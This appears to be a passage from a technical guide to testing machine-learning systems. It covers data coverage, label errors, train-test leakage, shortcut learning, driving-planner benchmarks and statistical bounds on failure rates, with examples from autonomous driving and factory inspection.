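| Overcast | Adult, mostly hidden | Older adult, in full view | Child, partly hidden | Adult, mostly hidden |
| Rain | Older adult, partly hidden | Child, mostly hidden | Adult, in full view | Older adult, partly hidden |
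| Fog | Child, in full view | Adult, partly hidden | Older adult, mostly hidden | Child, in full view |
| Snow | Adult, mostly hidden | Older adult, in full view | Child, partly hidden | Adult, mostly hidden |

At 300 images per cell, the team needs only 6,000 images, a ninth of the original number. But the only mostly hidden child in the table appears at dusk in the rain, so these images would not reveal a detector's failure on mostly hidden children at night, which involves three conditions at once. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage as the share of valid combinations of a given size that a data set contains. The table contains all 83 pairs of conditions but only 67 of the 201 combinations of three, and no choice of 20 cells could contain more than 80.

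According to *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), testing combinations of two to four conditions finds more than 90% of failures in real-world software. That figure is for software in general, and a learned model may respond to more complicated combinations. A sensible compromise is to use pairwise coverage for most conditions and fill every cell for the worst hazards. Covering children on both kinds of street at night, in all weather and at all degrees of occlusion, would add 26 cells to the table, for a total of 46 cells and 13,800 images.

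Covering a high proportion of situations doesn't guarantee that a test will find faults. Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, inserted seven faults into the software of a simulated car and compared two ways of generating test maps. One skipped any map whose situation it had already tested, while the other ran random maps for the same computing time. The first covered about 80% of 216 situations and the second only 36%, but the first was only very slightly better at finding the faults.

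The choice of conditions may explain this. Hawkins and Alexander defined their situations by three distances, including the distance from the car's starting point to its destination, mostly because these were easy to implement. A fault such as a shorter range for detecting road markings could show up at almost any of these distances. They also chose faults that were easy to trigger, which would favour random testing. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites a more encouraging finding, that data sets with greater coverage produced better models.

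A team should choose conditions that could plausibly cause a failure, such as age, since detectors miss children more often than adults. A grid of these conditions still leaves out any that nobody thought of, though the Good-Turing estimate can give a rough idea of how often new kinds of case will appear.

### Filling the gaps

The most direct way to fill an empty cell is to record the missing scenes, but this can be slow. Hüger found two dark frames among 1,000. At that rate, a team would need about 150,000 frames of ordinary driving to get 300 dark ones, and most of those would probably not show a child. Driving at night near playgrounds and stations would be quicker. For the most dangerous scenes, teams have to use dummies or actors, which may not move like a startled child.

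The number of images is also a poor measure of what a team has collected. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 300 images in ten seconds, so footage of one child on one street could meet a minimum image count. Requirements should also set a minimum number of different people and places. Vieira and colleagues found that training on more bearings helped even when the total amount of training stayed about the same.

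Simulation can produce data for any cell on demand, including scenes too dangerous to stage, and the labels are exact because the program records where it placed each object. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend simulators for rare and hazardous scenes but report no measured benefit. The main risk is that a model will learn from details that exist only in the simulation. Artificial conditions have caused a similar problem even with real machines. Vieira and colleagues excluded deliberately damaged bearings from one of their data sets because earlier research had found that models trained on them did poorly on bearings with natural wear. Those bearings were physical parts on a test rig, so they were much closer to the real thing than a simulated pedestrian is.

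Generative models can create realistic images of rare scenes, or change the weather in an existing photograph. But a model trained on few images of half-hidden children at night may draw them badly, and someone still has to check that each image matches its label. The evidence for simpler alterations is better. The inspection methods trained on artificially altered pictures lost only 4–5% of their score when the lighting changed, though they also differed from the older methods in other ways.

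Reweighting requires no new images. The developers give rare cases more influence on the average penalty that training reduces:

weighted average penalty = (w₁ × penalty₁ + … + wₙ × penaltyₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

If 100 of 10,000 images show half-hidden children, they normally have 1% of the total weight. Giving each of them a weight of ten raises their share to 1,000/10,900, or about 9%. Training then penalises errors on these images more heavily, but the model still has only 100 examples to learn from and may memorise them. A wrong label among them also counts ten times as much, and reweighting cannot help a cell that has no examples. Reweighting takes almost no extra work, so it is worth trying first if the cell already contains a good variety of cases.

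Whichever method a team uses, the team should measure its benefit on real images from the cell in question. If the training and test images come from the same simulator, a higher score may only mean that the model has adapted to that simulator. The simulated shadows in the ISO/PAS 8800 case are weak evidence for this reason, though they may be useful for exposing faults.

### Finding wrong labels

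Images in the right cells are of little use if their labels are wrong. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four widely used data sets, two of them from driving. Several people in turn marked every object they could find, others drew a box around each one, and at least 11 more people classified it. Experts then checked 500 or 600 images per data set for objects that were still missing.

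| Data set | Visible objects without a label | Missing labels for larger, clear objects, relative to original labels | Wrong class among labelled objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (driving) | 41.5% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Cityscapes (driving) | 11.1% | 3.6% | 2.4% |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 13.1% | 7.3% | 3.9% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 18.6% | 2.4% | 1.4% |

The figure of 41.5% for KITTI is misleading on its own because it includes objects in areas that KITTI's makers marked as "don't care". Among objects at least 40 pixels high that at least 80% of annotators agreed on, the missing labels amounted to only 2.4% of the original number. The lower figure is probably more relevant for a car about to brake. But a pedestrian who is small in the image now may be close a few seconds later, so a carmaker should use the car's speed and stopping distance to decide how small an object it has to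 label.

The labels have a large effect on test scores. One detector trained on KITTI's original labels scored 78.5% for average precision, which combines precision and detection rate, but only 27.3% when Penquitt and colleagues tested it against the new labels. It had presumably learned to ignore objects the original labels left out. Penquitt and colleagues describe the model rankings as largely stable across the four data sets, but on KITTI another model, which did not depend on the original labels in this way, rose from 29.2% to 39.4% and moved from fourth place to first.

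Having 11 people check every object is expensive, so developers use software to select the labels most likely to be wrong. One method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published in 2021 for data sets where each image has one label. The developers divide the images into, say, five parts and train five models, each on a different four of the parts. Each model then estimates the probability of every class for the images it was not trained on, so it cannot repeat a label it has memorised.

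The software next calculates a threshold for each class:

threshold for a class = average estimated probability of that class among the images labelled with it

The software flags an image as probably mislabelled if the estimated probability of a class other than its label reaches that class's threshold. Suppose that, for the robot-arm camera, images labelled "person" have an average estimated probability of 90% for "person", which is then the threshold for that class. The software would flag an image labelled "empty" if the estimate for "person" was 94%, but not if it was 70%. Each class has its own threshold because a model may be generally more confident about one class than another.

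Confident learning is worse at finding consistent errors, such as labelling every picture where only a boot is visible as "empty", because all five models learn these errors and predict the same wrong labels.

To find objects that have no label at all, the software runs a detector on the images and lists each detection that has no matching label. Penquitt and colleagues found that checking the whole list for KITTI would reveal nearly all the errors, but fewer than 2% of the detections checked would be real errors. Checking only the detections with the highest confidence worked much better. In KITTI, this revealed 62% of the errors, and 57% of the detections checked were real errors. In Cityscapes, the figures were only 44% and 28%.

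Three specialised error-finding methods did worse than this simple ranking, although such methods had performed well on simulated errors. *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (2023) explains that researchers used simulated errors because the KITTI, COCO and Pascal VOC datasets contained so many real errors in unknown places that nobody could check a method's results automatically. Real errors are probably harder to find because annotators and detectors both tend to overlook small or hidden objects.

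These tools help a team correct labels, but they can't establish how many errors remain. To estimate that, the team should have experts relabel a random sample without seeing the existing labels. If they find errors in 12 of 400 labels, the error rate is about 3%. A sample that the software selected would give a much higher rate and reveal little about the rest of the data.

### When annotators disagree

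Relabelling depends on knowing the right answer, which may be impossible for some objects in a blurred image. Penquitt and colleagues therefore kept the annotators' answers as a soft label, a probability for each class. If seven of 11 people see a pedestrian and four see a cyclist, the soft label is 64% pedestrian and 36% cyclist. Training on soft labels improved the detectors only slightly in early experiments. The labels are still useful for testing, because a model that gives one class a 99% probability when annotators are divided is overconfident.

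The way a team asks annotators to label data can create false agreement. Penquitt and colleagues showed annotators a suggested class and asked them to confirm or change it. For kitchen objects in COCO, this raised the share choosing that class by 16.8 percentage points compared with giving no suggestion. It had no such effect for KITTI, perhaps because cars and pedestrians are easier to recognise. Teams that let software draft labels should watch for this bias. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a 33–36% reduction in manual work from such drafts, but annotators who tend to accept suggestions will also accept some of the software's mistakes.

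Inspectors can disagree about a product defect for several reasons. Suppose six of 11 inspectors reject a part because its photograph shows a faint scratch. If the others overlooked the scratch, a second look will resolve the disagreement. If they saw it but could not judge its depth from the photograph, the plant needs to measure the part. If everyone agrees on the depth but not on whether it matters, the plant has no clear standard. Adding inspectors would only measure the disagreement more precisely, so the plant's engineers have to set a limit, such as a maximum depth, and the inspectors then have to relabel the earlier parts.

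No measurement can settle whether a post is offensive. The same word may be friendly between members of a group and insulting from an outsider, and people in the group may disagree about it. Suppose 11 people label a post, and only the three who belong to the group it mentions find it offensive. A majority vote labels the post "acceptable". A soft label records that 27% objected, but not that all three group members did. To keep that information, the company has to store each answer with the relevant facts about the person who gave it, which raises privacy questions.

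The company also has to decide whose judgement counts, which it cannot settle with better statistics. It could remove a post if most members of the targeted group object, or it could require broad agreement because it considers wrongful removal worse than leaving a harmful post up. Whatever it chooses, it should publish the rule and report the model's errors separately for each group of annotators. A single accuracy figure is hard to interpret because annotators disagree. On the post above, no answer could match the judgement of more than eight of the 11 people.

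But some reviewers disagree because they misunderstand a phrase, not because they have different opinions about whether it is offensive. Meta's reviewers may have made this mistake with the Palestinian dialect. The remedy is to hire people who know the dialect, because treating all the answers as equally valid would hide the errors.

### Keeping training and test data apart

Even with perfect labels, a test score is misleading if the test cases are too similar to the training cases. This problem, called leakage, typically occurs when a team splits its data at random, so that neighbouring frames of one video, or two recordings of one machine, are divided between the training and test sets.

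Vieira and colleagues measured the effect for bearing faults by testing the same trained models on different sets of recordings. They scored the models by AUROC, on which guessing would give 50%.

| Test recordings | Paderborn, raw vibration | Paderborn, processed vibration | Ottawa, raw vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only bearings absent from training | 54.3% | 77.0% | 87.3% |
| Include training bearings in a different condition | 86.9% | 87.8% | 90.2% |
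| Later parts of the training recordings | 98.6% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

When trained on raw vibration data from Paderborn University, the model did little better than guessing on new bearings but looked almost perfect on later parts of recordings it had already learned from. Testing under a different load or speed didn't solve the problem, because the model could still recognise the individual bearing. The effect was smaller in the data from the University of Ottawa, where the models also did much better on new bearings.

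Leakage can also lead a team to choose the wrong design. Processing the signal to bring out the pattern of a fault raised the score by almost 23 points for new bearings in the Paderborn data, but this advantage nearly disappeared in the test on later parts of the same recordings. Vieira and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation of 48 bearings, where they knew that no method could exceed 90.3% accuracy by detecting faults alone. With leakage, both methods they tried exceeded this limit. The method that scored higher with leakage did worse on new bearings once the training data included at least four bearings.

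An earlier study, *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (2024), found a similar fall with bearings from Case Western Reserve University. Accuracy was 95% when the researchers split the recordings by load, but 53% when they split them by fault size, so that no faulty bearing appeared in both the training and test data. Training on fewer bearings may again explain some of the fall, but recordings of healthy bearings still leaked between the two sets, so even 53% may be too high.

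Such splits are still common. Vieira and colleagues reviewed 18 papers from 2025. Eight split their recordings at random, nine split them by operating condition, and one did not describe its split.

Information leaks between the training and test sets of driving data when both cover the same places, as well as when they contain neighbouring video frames. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a study of two public data sets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, whose training and test drives often pass through the same locations. Software that draws road maps from sensor readings scored much lower once the researchers separated the locations. In another study they describe, researchers searched for nearly identical images with perceptual hashing, which gives each image a short code that changes little when the image changes little. This can find two frames from the same second of video, but probably not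 the same street photographed from the other direction.

The safest rule is to split the training and test data by whatever will be new when the system is in use. Data for a bearing monitor should be split by bearing, since maintenance staff replace bearings. Data for a pedestrian detector should be split by person and street, so a team should assign whole drives and locations to either the training or the test set before extracting any images. If the car will drive in only one city, the test may include that city's streets, but the score will then apply only there.

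A strict split makes good coverage harder. If the 300 images in a cell come from six children and two of those children are in the test set, that cell is tested on only two children. This is another reason to set a minimum number of people for each cell before data collection begins.

### Recording versions

Data sets change throughout a product's life as the team corrects labels, adds examples of new conditions and removes duplicates. For each trained model, the team should record the exact files, labels, labelling instructions and data split used, as well as where each image came from and which requirement it was meant to satisfy. If the team later finds that an annotator misunderstood the instructions, it can find all of that person's labels and every model trained on them.

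The team should freeze each version of the dataset and make any correction in a new one. After a correction, it should score the old and new models on the same corrected test labels. Otherwise it cannot tell whether a change in the score comes from the model or the labels. In the KITTI example, the detector's score fell from 78.5% to 27.3% although the detector had not changed.

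## Testing whether the model learnt the right thing

A strict split between training and test data ensures that the test cases are new, but they may still contain the same shortcut as the training data, such as the lamp in the robot-arm photographs.

### Rules that a test set cannot separate

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the problem with pictures of stars and moons. In every training picture, a star appeared at the top right or bottom left, and a moon at the top left or bottom right. A small neural network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers changed the positions, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned to use the shapes' positions instead of their appearance.

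At least three rules fit the training pictures: shape, position and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three give the same answers on the held-out pictures, so testing on more of them can't show which rule the network uses. That requires a picture on which the rules give different answers, such as a star at the top left.

A model that detected pneumonia in X-rays did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. Geirhos and colleagues explain that it had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

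More data of the same kind may not help. *SpurAudio* (2026) tested audio classifiers that learn a new class from a few examples, and found an accuracy gap of about 10% when the background sound changed. The gap was larger with five examples per class than with one.

Removing a shortcut from a trained model is also difficult. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcuts are spread through the whole network, with early layers mostly picking up the misleading cue and later layers mostly losing the intended one. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that in one simple model, the easy cue competes with the real signal and eventually suppresses it. Deep Feature Reweighting, a popular repair method, assumes that the network has learned both, so it could fail when the real signal is suppressed. The proof may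 not apply to large networks, but it is a reason to retest a model after repairing it.

### Models that differ only by chance

A model may not learn the right rule even when its training data contain enough information to do so. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

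Researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on the same pictures. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the parameters' starting values. They then tested every copy on ordinary pictures and on heavily altered versions of those pictures.

| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
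| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The copies' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on unaltered ones, and their scores on unaltered pictures hardly helped to predict which would do best on pixelated ones. A much larger model was more accurate on all of these tests, but the accuracy of its copies on pictures with altered contrast still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

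D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect in ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease. The models' performance varied more on images from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test. Only 287 images came from that camera, but chance alone does not easily explain the difference. A factory that replaces its inspection camera takes a similar risk.

The differences can also affect safety. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, compared two simulated driving models that differed only in their random seed. One collided with other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop for no reason and run out of time. A team therefore has to test the exact model it will install, and test again after retraining, even if the data and settings are unchanged.

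### Four tests

Teams can look for a wrongly learned rule with four tests, roughly in order of cost:

1. Score each slice separately. This needs no new data if the test set already covers the required situations. It can't reveal a shortcut that works in every slice, and it gives no result for a slice without cases.
2. Remove or change a suspected cue, leave everything else alone and compare the outputs. This can show that the model depends on the cue, but it can't find a cue that nobody suspected.
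3. Test at a site, or on a machine, that is absent from the training data. This can expose unsuspected cues if they differ there. A fall in the score does not identify its cause, and a good score may not hold at the next site.
4. Test the whole system in a simulation where its actions alter what it senses next. This can reveal small errors that build up, but not failures that depend on something the simulator leaves out.

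Geirhos and colleagues recommend that a test with changed data differ clearly from the training data, have a well-defined right answer and be hard enough that most current models struggle. The last criterion suits a research benchmark better than a factory. If a condition occurs in the plant, it is worth testing even if every model passes.

### A clamp that predicts defects

Suppose a factory photographs good parts on its conveyor, while inspectors take defective parts to a bench, where a clamp holds each one for its photograph. The clamp therefore appears in every picture of a defective part and in none of the good ones. On held-out pictures, a model trained on such pictures to detect defects flags 196 of 200 defective parts (98%) and 10 of 1,000 good ones (1%).

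The clamp is present in all the defective cases, so scoring the model separately by type of defect or size of part would not reveal a problem. Revealing it would require defective parts without a clamp, and the data contains none. Counting how often the clamp appears with each label would expose this gap before training begins.

To test the cue, the engineers photograph 200 defective and 200 good parts on the conveyor, each once with the clamp and once without it. The camera and lighting stay the same.

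| | Flagged with clamp | Flagged without clamp |
|---|---|---|
| Defective parts | 196 of 200 (98%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |
| Good parts | 188 of 200 (94%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |

Adding the clamp to a good part raises the share flagged from 1% to 94%, while a real defect without the clamp raises it only to 12%. The model has mainly learned to detect the clamp, and it would miss 88% of defective parts on the conveyor, where there is no clamp. If it had learned to detect defects, the clamp would make little difference to the share flagged among either good or defective parts.

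In the original test, every defective part had the clamp and no good part did, so a model that detected the clamp would give the same answers as one that detected defects.

Covering the clamp with a grey box in the existing pictures would be quicker, but the box is itself unfamiliar and might change the output. Engineers who do this should also cover an equal area of background as a comparison. If the model had passed, that would have shown only that it didn't rely on the clamp. It might still have relied on another difference, such as the lamp at that bench.

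A test at a second plant, where the camera also photographs defective parts on a conveyor, would probably show the same poor detection rate. But the engineers would not know whether the clamp, the lighting or a different supplier's steel was to blame.

### What heat maps can add

An explanation heat map colours the areas of a picture that most affected the model's output. It might highlight the clamp, which would suggest testing whether the model relies on it. However, if the clamp grips the part beside a scratch, a bright patch there could mean that the model is using either the clamp or the scratch.

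Some heat maps also depend little on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced models' learned parameters with random ones, and some widely used methods still produced similar maps. A later study led by Adebayo, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), found that the explanation methods it tested were ineffective at revealing a misleading cue that users did not already know about.

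Newer results give some support for using explanations to find shortcuts. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five misleading sounds in training data, and the models learned four of them as shortcuts. A method that looks for sounds recurring in the explanations clearly identified three. Its output for the fourth, wind, showed only a continuous sound. It did not report shortcuts in models that had none. These were planted cues in audio, so the result may not hold for subtle cues in factory pictures. Heat maps are still an easy way to choose cues for the second test, but a sensible-looking map is weak evidence that a model has no shortcut.

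### Learning from effects in driving

Many driving models learn by imitation. Engineers record what drivers see and do, then train the model to choose the same steering and braking. The recordings contain the drivers' actions but not the reasons for them.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the danger with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. If the camera can see the light, the model can learn to brake when the light is on. This matches the recordings almost perfectly. On the road, however, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so the model may fail to brake for a pedestrian. It has mistaken an effect of braking for its cause.

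The dashboard example is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues measured the same effect in simple control tasks and video games by giving models the previous action as an extra input. In Pong, the model with this input was better than the one without it at predicting expert moves held out from training, but it scored lower when it played the game.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reproduces earlier results for a model that drove a car in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. When the model was also given the car's past positions, it had a lower prediction error on held-out data, but it drove 46% less far and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The number of collisions varied widely, so the size of that increase is uncertain.

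Codevilla and colleagues found another version of this confusion in simulated city driving. In recordings, a car that is standing still usually remains still a moment later, so the model learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, and some cars stopped and never moved off. Such failures became more common as the researchers increased the training data from 2 to 100 hours, and in most scenarios the best results came from 10 hours. Also training the model to estimate its speed from the camera image reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

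### Planners that barely need their cameras

Researchers often test a planner open-loop, comparing its proposed path with a human driver's recorded path without letting the planner move the car. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, built a planner with no cameras for such a test on the nuScenes data set. Its only inputs were the car's velocity, acceleration and yaw angle, and a driving command such as "turn left".

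Its paths were on average 0.35 metres from the human driver's over the next three seconds. VAD and UniAD, two leading planners that use cameras, were off by 0.37 and 0.46 metres. Li and colleagues then changed VAD's inputs to see which ones it relied on.

| Change to VAD's inputs | Average error | Paths that hit a kerb |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 2.47% |
| Blank camera images | 0.46 m | 3.71% |
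| Velocity halved | 3.19 m | 2.83% |

Blank images added only 9 centimetres to the error, although VAD could no longer detect anything. The large error at half the velocity is weaker evidence, because any good planner would propose a shorter path for a slower car.

However, with blank images, the share of paths that hit a kerb rose by half, so VAD did make some use of its cameras. The usual distance measure hardly changed. One reason is that cars drive straight ahead in 73.9% of nuScenes, where continuing as before is usually right.

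Some newer designs try to prevent this shortcut. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) keeps data about the car's own motion out of the branch that interprets the scene, and reports that the planner relies on that data much less.

### What newer benchmarks changed

*NAVSIM* (2024) removed most of the easy scenes from its data. A simulated driver that holds its speed and direction scored 79% on the full data but only 22% on the filtered set, while human drivers scored 91% and 95%. These results are partly due to the filter itself, which removed scenes where the simple driver did well or the human did badly. Still, a planner can no longer get a good score just by holding its speed and direction.

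NAVSIM also replaced distance from the human path with a score for the likely consequences:

score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × time margin + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each term runs from 0 to 1, so leaving the road reduces the score to zero. But the planner chooses a path only once per four-second scene, and other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever it does. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore still classes NAVSIM as open-loop. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a second version, which adds a stage with synthetic views that depend on the planner's first choice.

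In a closed-loop test, the planner's actions determine what it sees next. Bench2Drive runs such tests on 220 simulated routes with traffic that reacts. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results to see whether open-loop tests, which are easier to run, predict Bench2Drive's driving score. Distance from the human path was a poor predictor, with a rank correlation of −0.36 across seven planners (−1 would be perfect). NAVSIM's score was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight planners.

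These are small samples, and both scores partly reward reaching the destination. NAVSIM's progress term correlated at 0.83 with the Bench2Drive score, and its collision term at 0.45. All eight planners had collision scores between 97.8 and 99.5, which left little difference to measure. A buyer who cares about safety should therefore look at collisions separately.

A closed-loop test can also give a planner credit for driving it did not do. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that Bench2Drive's default controller often replaced the planner's steering with its own, aimed at the next point on the route. When they switched this off on a ten-route subset, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's hardly changed.

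A car that ignored its sensors, drove at a constant 5 metres per second and steered towards the route points scored 48.6 under the default settings, within five points of both planners. The test used only ten routes, so the scores are imprecise, but any team can run a similar sensor-blind driver on its own test. If that driver scores nearly as well as the real system, the test is a poor measure of perception.

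Bench2Drive's comfort score had a similar fault. It rewarded standing still, and its correlation with time spent stationary was 0.97 across eight models.

### From simulation to the road

These comparisons do not show whether success in a simulator predicts success on a road. Li and colleagues object that closed-loop simulation differs considerably from the real world, because camera images and other drivers' behaviour are hard to simulate. *DriveE2E* (2025) replays real vehicles' movements to make the traffic more realistic, but the replayed vehicles cannot react to the tested car. If the tested car brakes earlier than the original driver did, a replayed car behind it may run into it.

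Those who rely on simulation reply that open-loop tests never expose a model to the results of its own mistakes, and that letting it make those mistakes on a public road would be dangerous. Simulators are also becoming more realistic. AlpaSim, for example, uses neural networks to generate photorealistic sensor data.

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that six versions of the carmaker's driving model ranked in the same order in real vehicles as in a simulator that had learned to generate driving scenes. The correlation between simulation and road results was −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking. The negative sign presumably means that versions with higher simulation scores had fewer incidents on the road.

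With only six versions, the true value of the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.99. Xiaomi also tested its own models in its own simulator, and gave these two behaviours as examples. The result is decent evidence that the simulator can help Xiaomi choose between versions of one model, but much weaker evidence that it would help with a different design. The simulator could also rank versions correctly and still give the wrong collision rate. Because it learns from recordings, it is likely to be least accurate in rare scenes missing from them.

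A team can check its simulator by recreating situations from its road tests, including some that the car failed. It should run the same software version that the car used on the road, then compare when the simulated and real cars brake and how close they come to other road users. If the simulated car passes a test that the real one failed, the team has little reason to trust other simulated passes in similar situations.

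## How much test evidence is enough

After choosing good tests, a team still has to decide how many the system must pass. A run without failures limits how often the system can plausibly fail, but doesn't prove that it never fails.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a share p of trials and the trials are independent. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, so it passes n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

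(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 trials are too few to show that. Even one failure would raise the bound considerably.

| Failures | Upper bound | Bound after 3,000 trials | Trials needed to support "below 1 in 1,000" |
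|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 1 in 630 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 1 in 480 | about 6,300 |

The team has to set the number of trials in advance. If it plans 3,000 trials but extends the test to 4,700 after one failure, a system that fails 1 time in 1,000 gets a second chance to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. If the team repairs the fault instead, it has a new system and should restart the count from zero.

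Trials are often not independent. Suppose 100 workers each walk past a camera 30 times. If the camera detects each worker either always or never, the 3,000 walks are really 100 trials, and the bound is 3%, not 0.1%. In less extreme cases, the effective number of trials is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of trials per worker and r is the correlation between results for the same worker. A correlation of only 0.1 reduces 3,000 walks to about 770 effective trials. A clean run gives no estimate of r, because all the results are the same, so a cautious team counts workers instead of walks.

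### Deaths per mile

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to driving, with each mile as a trial. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would need

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years.

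Most fleets that are safer than human drivers would fail this test. A fleet with half the human death rate would expect 1.5 deaths over the distance, and would have at least one 78% of the time. A fairer test allows for deaths and compares the two rates, but it takes much longer:

miles = a × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − a))²

Here h is the human rate and a is the fleet's true rate. The first number sets the confidence at 95%, and the second gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. A fleet with a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers would have to drive about 11 billion miles to show the improvement, which would take the same hundred cars roughly 500 years. Showing the same improvement in reported injuries would take 161 million miles, because injuries are much more common than deaths.

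Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, nearly the distance in the first calculation. But Waymo considers this too few for a statistically significant result on deaths. That distance is also the wrong target for Waymo, because it is based on the national death rate, which includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets.

### When the software changes

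A bound applies only to the version the team tested. An update can introduce a fault in behaviour that nobody meant to change, and D'Amour and colleagues found that even retraining with a different random seed can alter how a model behaves in unusual conditions. Strictly, every update sets n back to zero. Engineers can keep some of the earlier evidence if they can show that a change doesn't affect it, which is easier for a hand-written braking rule than for a retrained model.

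Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. It argues that dividing them would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that studies of automatic emergency braking also group several makers' systems. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the cars' overall effect, but a large pool of old miles could hide a worse new release. Waymo's human benchmark is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a new release would need to drive about 3/0.21 = 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it was better than the benchmark. At two million miles a week, NHTSA's figure for Waymo in 2025, this would take seven weeks, and the release would already be carrying passengers. Waymo therefore approves releases through a separate process before they go into service.

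### Bayesian methods and simulation

Bayesian methods reduce the number of new trials by counting earlier evidence. The team starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. One convenient kind of prior has the same effect as m earlier trials without failure, so the bound after n new clean trials becomes

p ≈ 3/(m + n)

Suppose the previous version passed 10,000 trials, and the team counts each as a fifth of a trial because the software has changed since. Then m is 2,000, and 1,000 new trials are enough to support the claim "below 1 in 1,000". A sceptic who counts each old trial as a twentieth gets an m of 500 and asks for 2,500 new trials. The formula doesn't determine the right weight, so the team should choose and justify its weight before testing, and report the result with the sceptic's weight as well.

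Kalra and Paddock suggest simulation as one of several ways to supplement road tests. It saves effort mainly by skipping uneventful miles. Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van once every 100,000 miles. A car would have to drive 300 million miles to meet 3,000 such children, but a simulator can run 3,000 versions of the scene directly. If the car avoids every child, the upper bound on its failure rate in this scene is one in 1,000 encounters, or one per 100 million miles.

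That result covers only one hazard and relies on the estimate of how often it occurs. It also relies on the simulator's accuracy, which more runs don't improve. If the simulator leaves out the glare that makes the car miss 1% of children on real roads, a million simulated runs won't reveal the fault.

Waymo simulated its own software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. It reported that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But crashes between human drivers are a poor source of situations that confuse software but not people, such as a pickup towed backwards at an angle.

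### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. For its human benchmark, the company uses police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

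| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The intervals are calculated from Waymo's crash counts on the assumption that the human rate is exact, so they don't allow for errors in that benchmark. The interval for serious injuries is the widest because it is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate.

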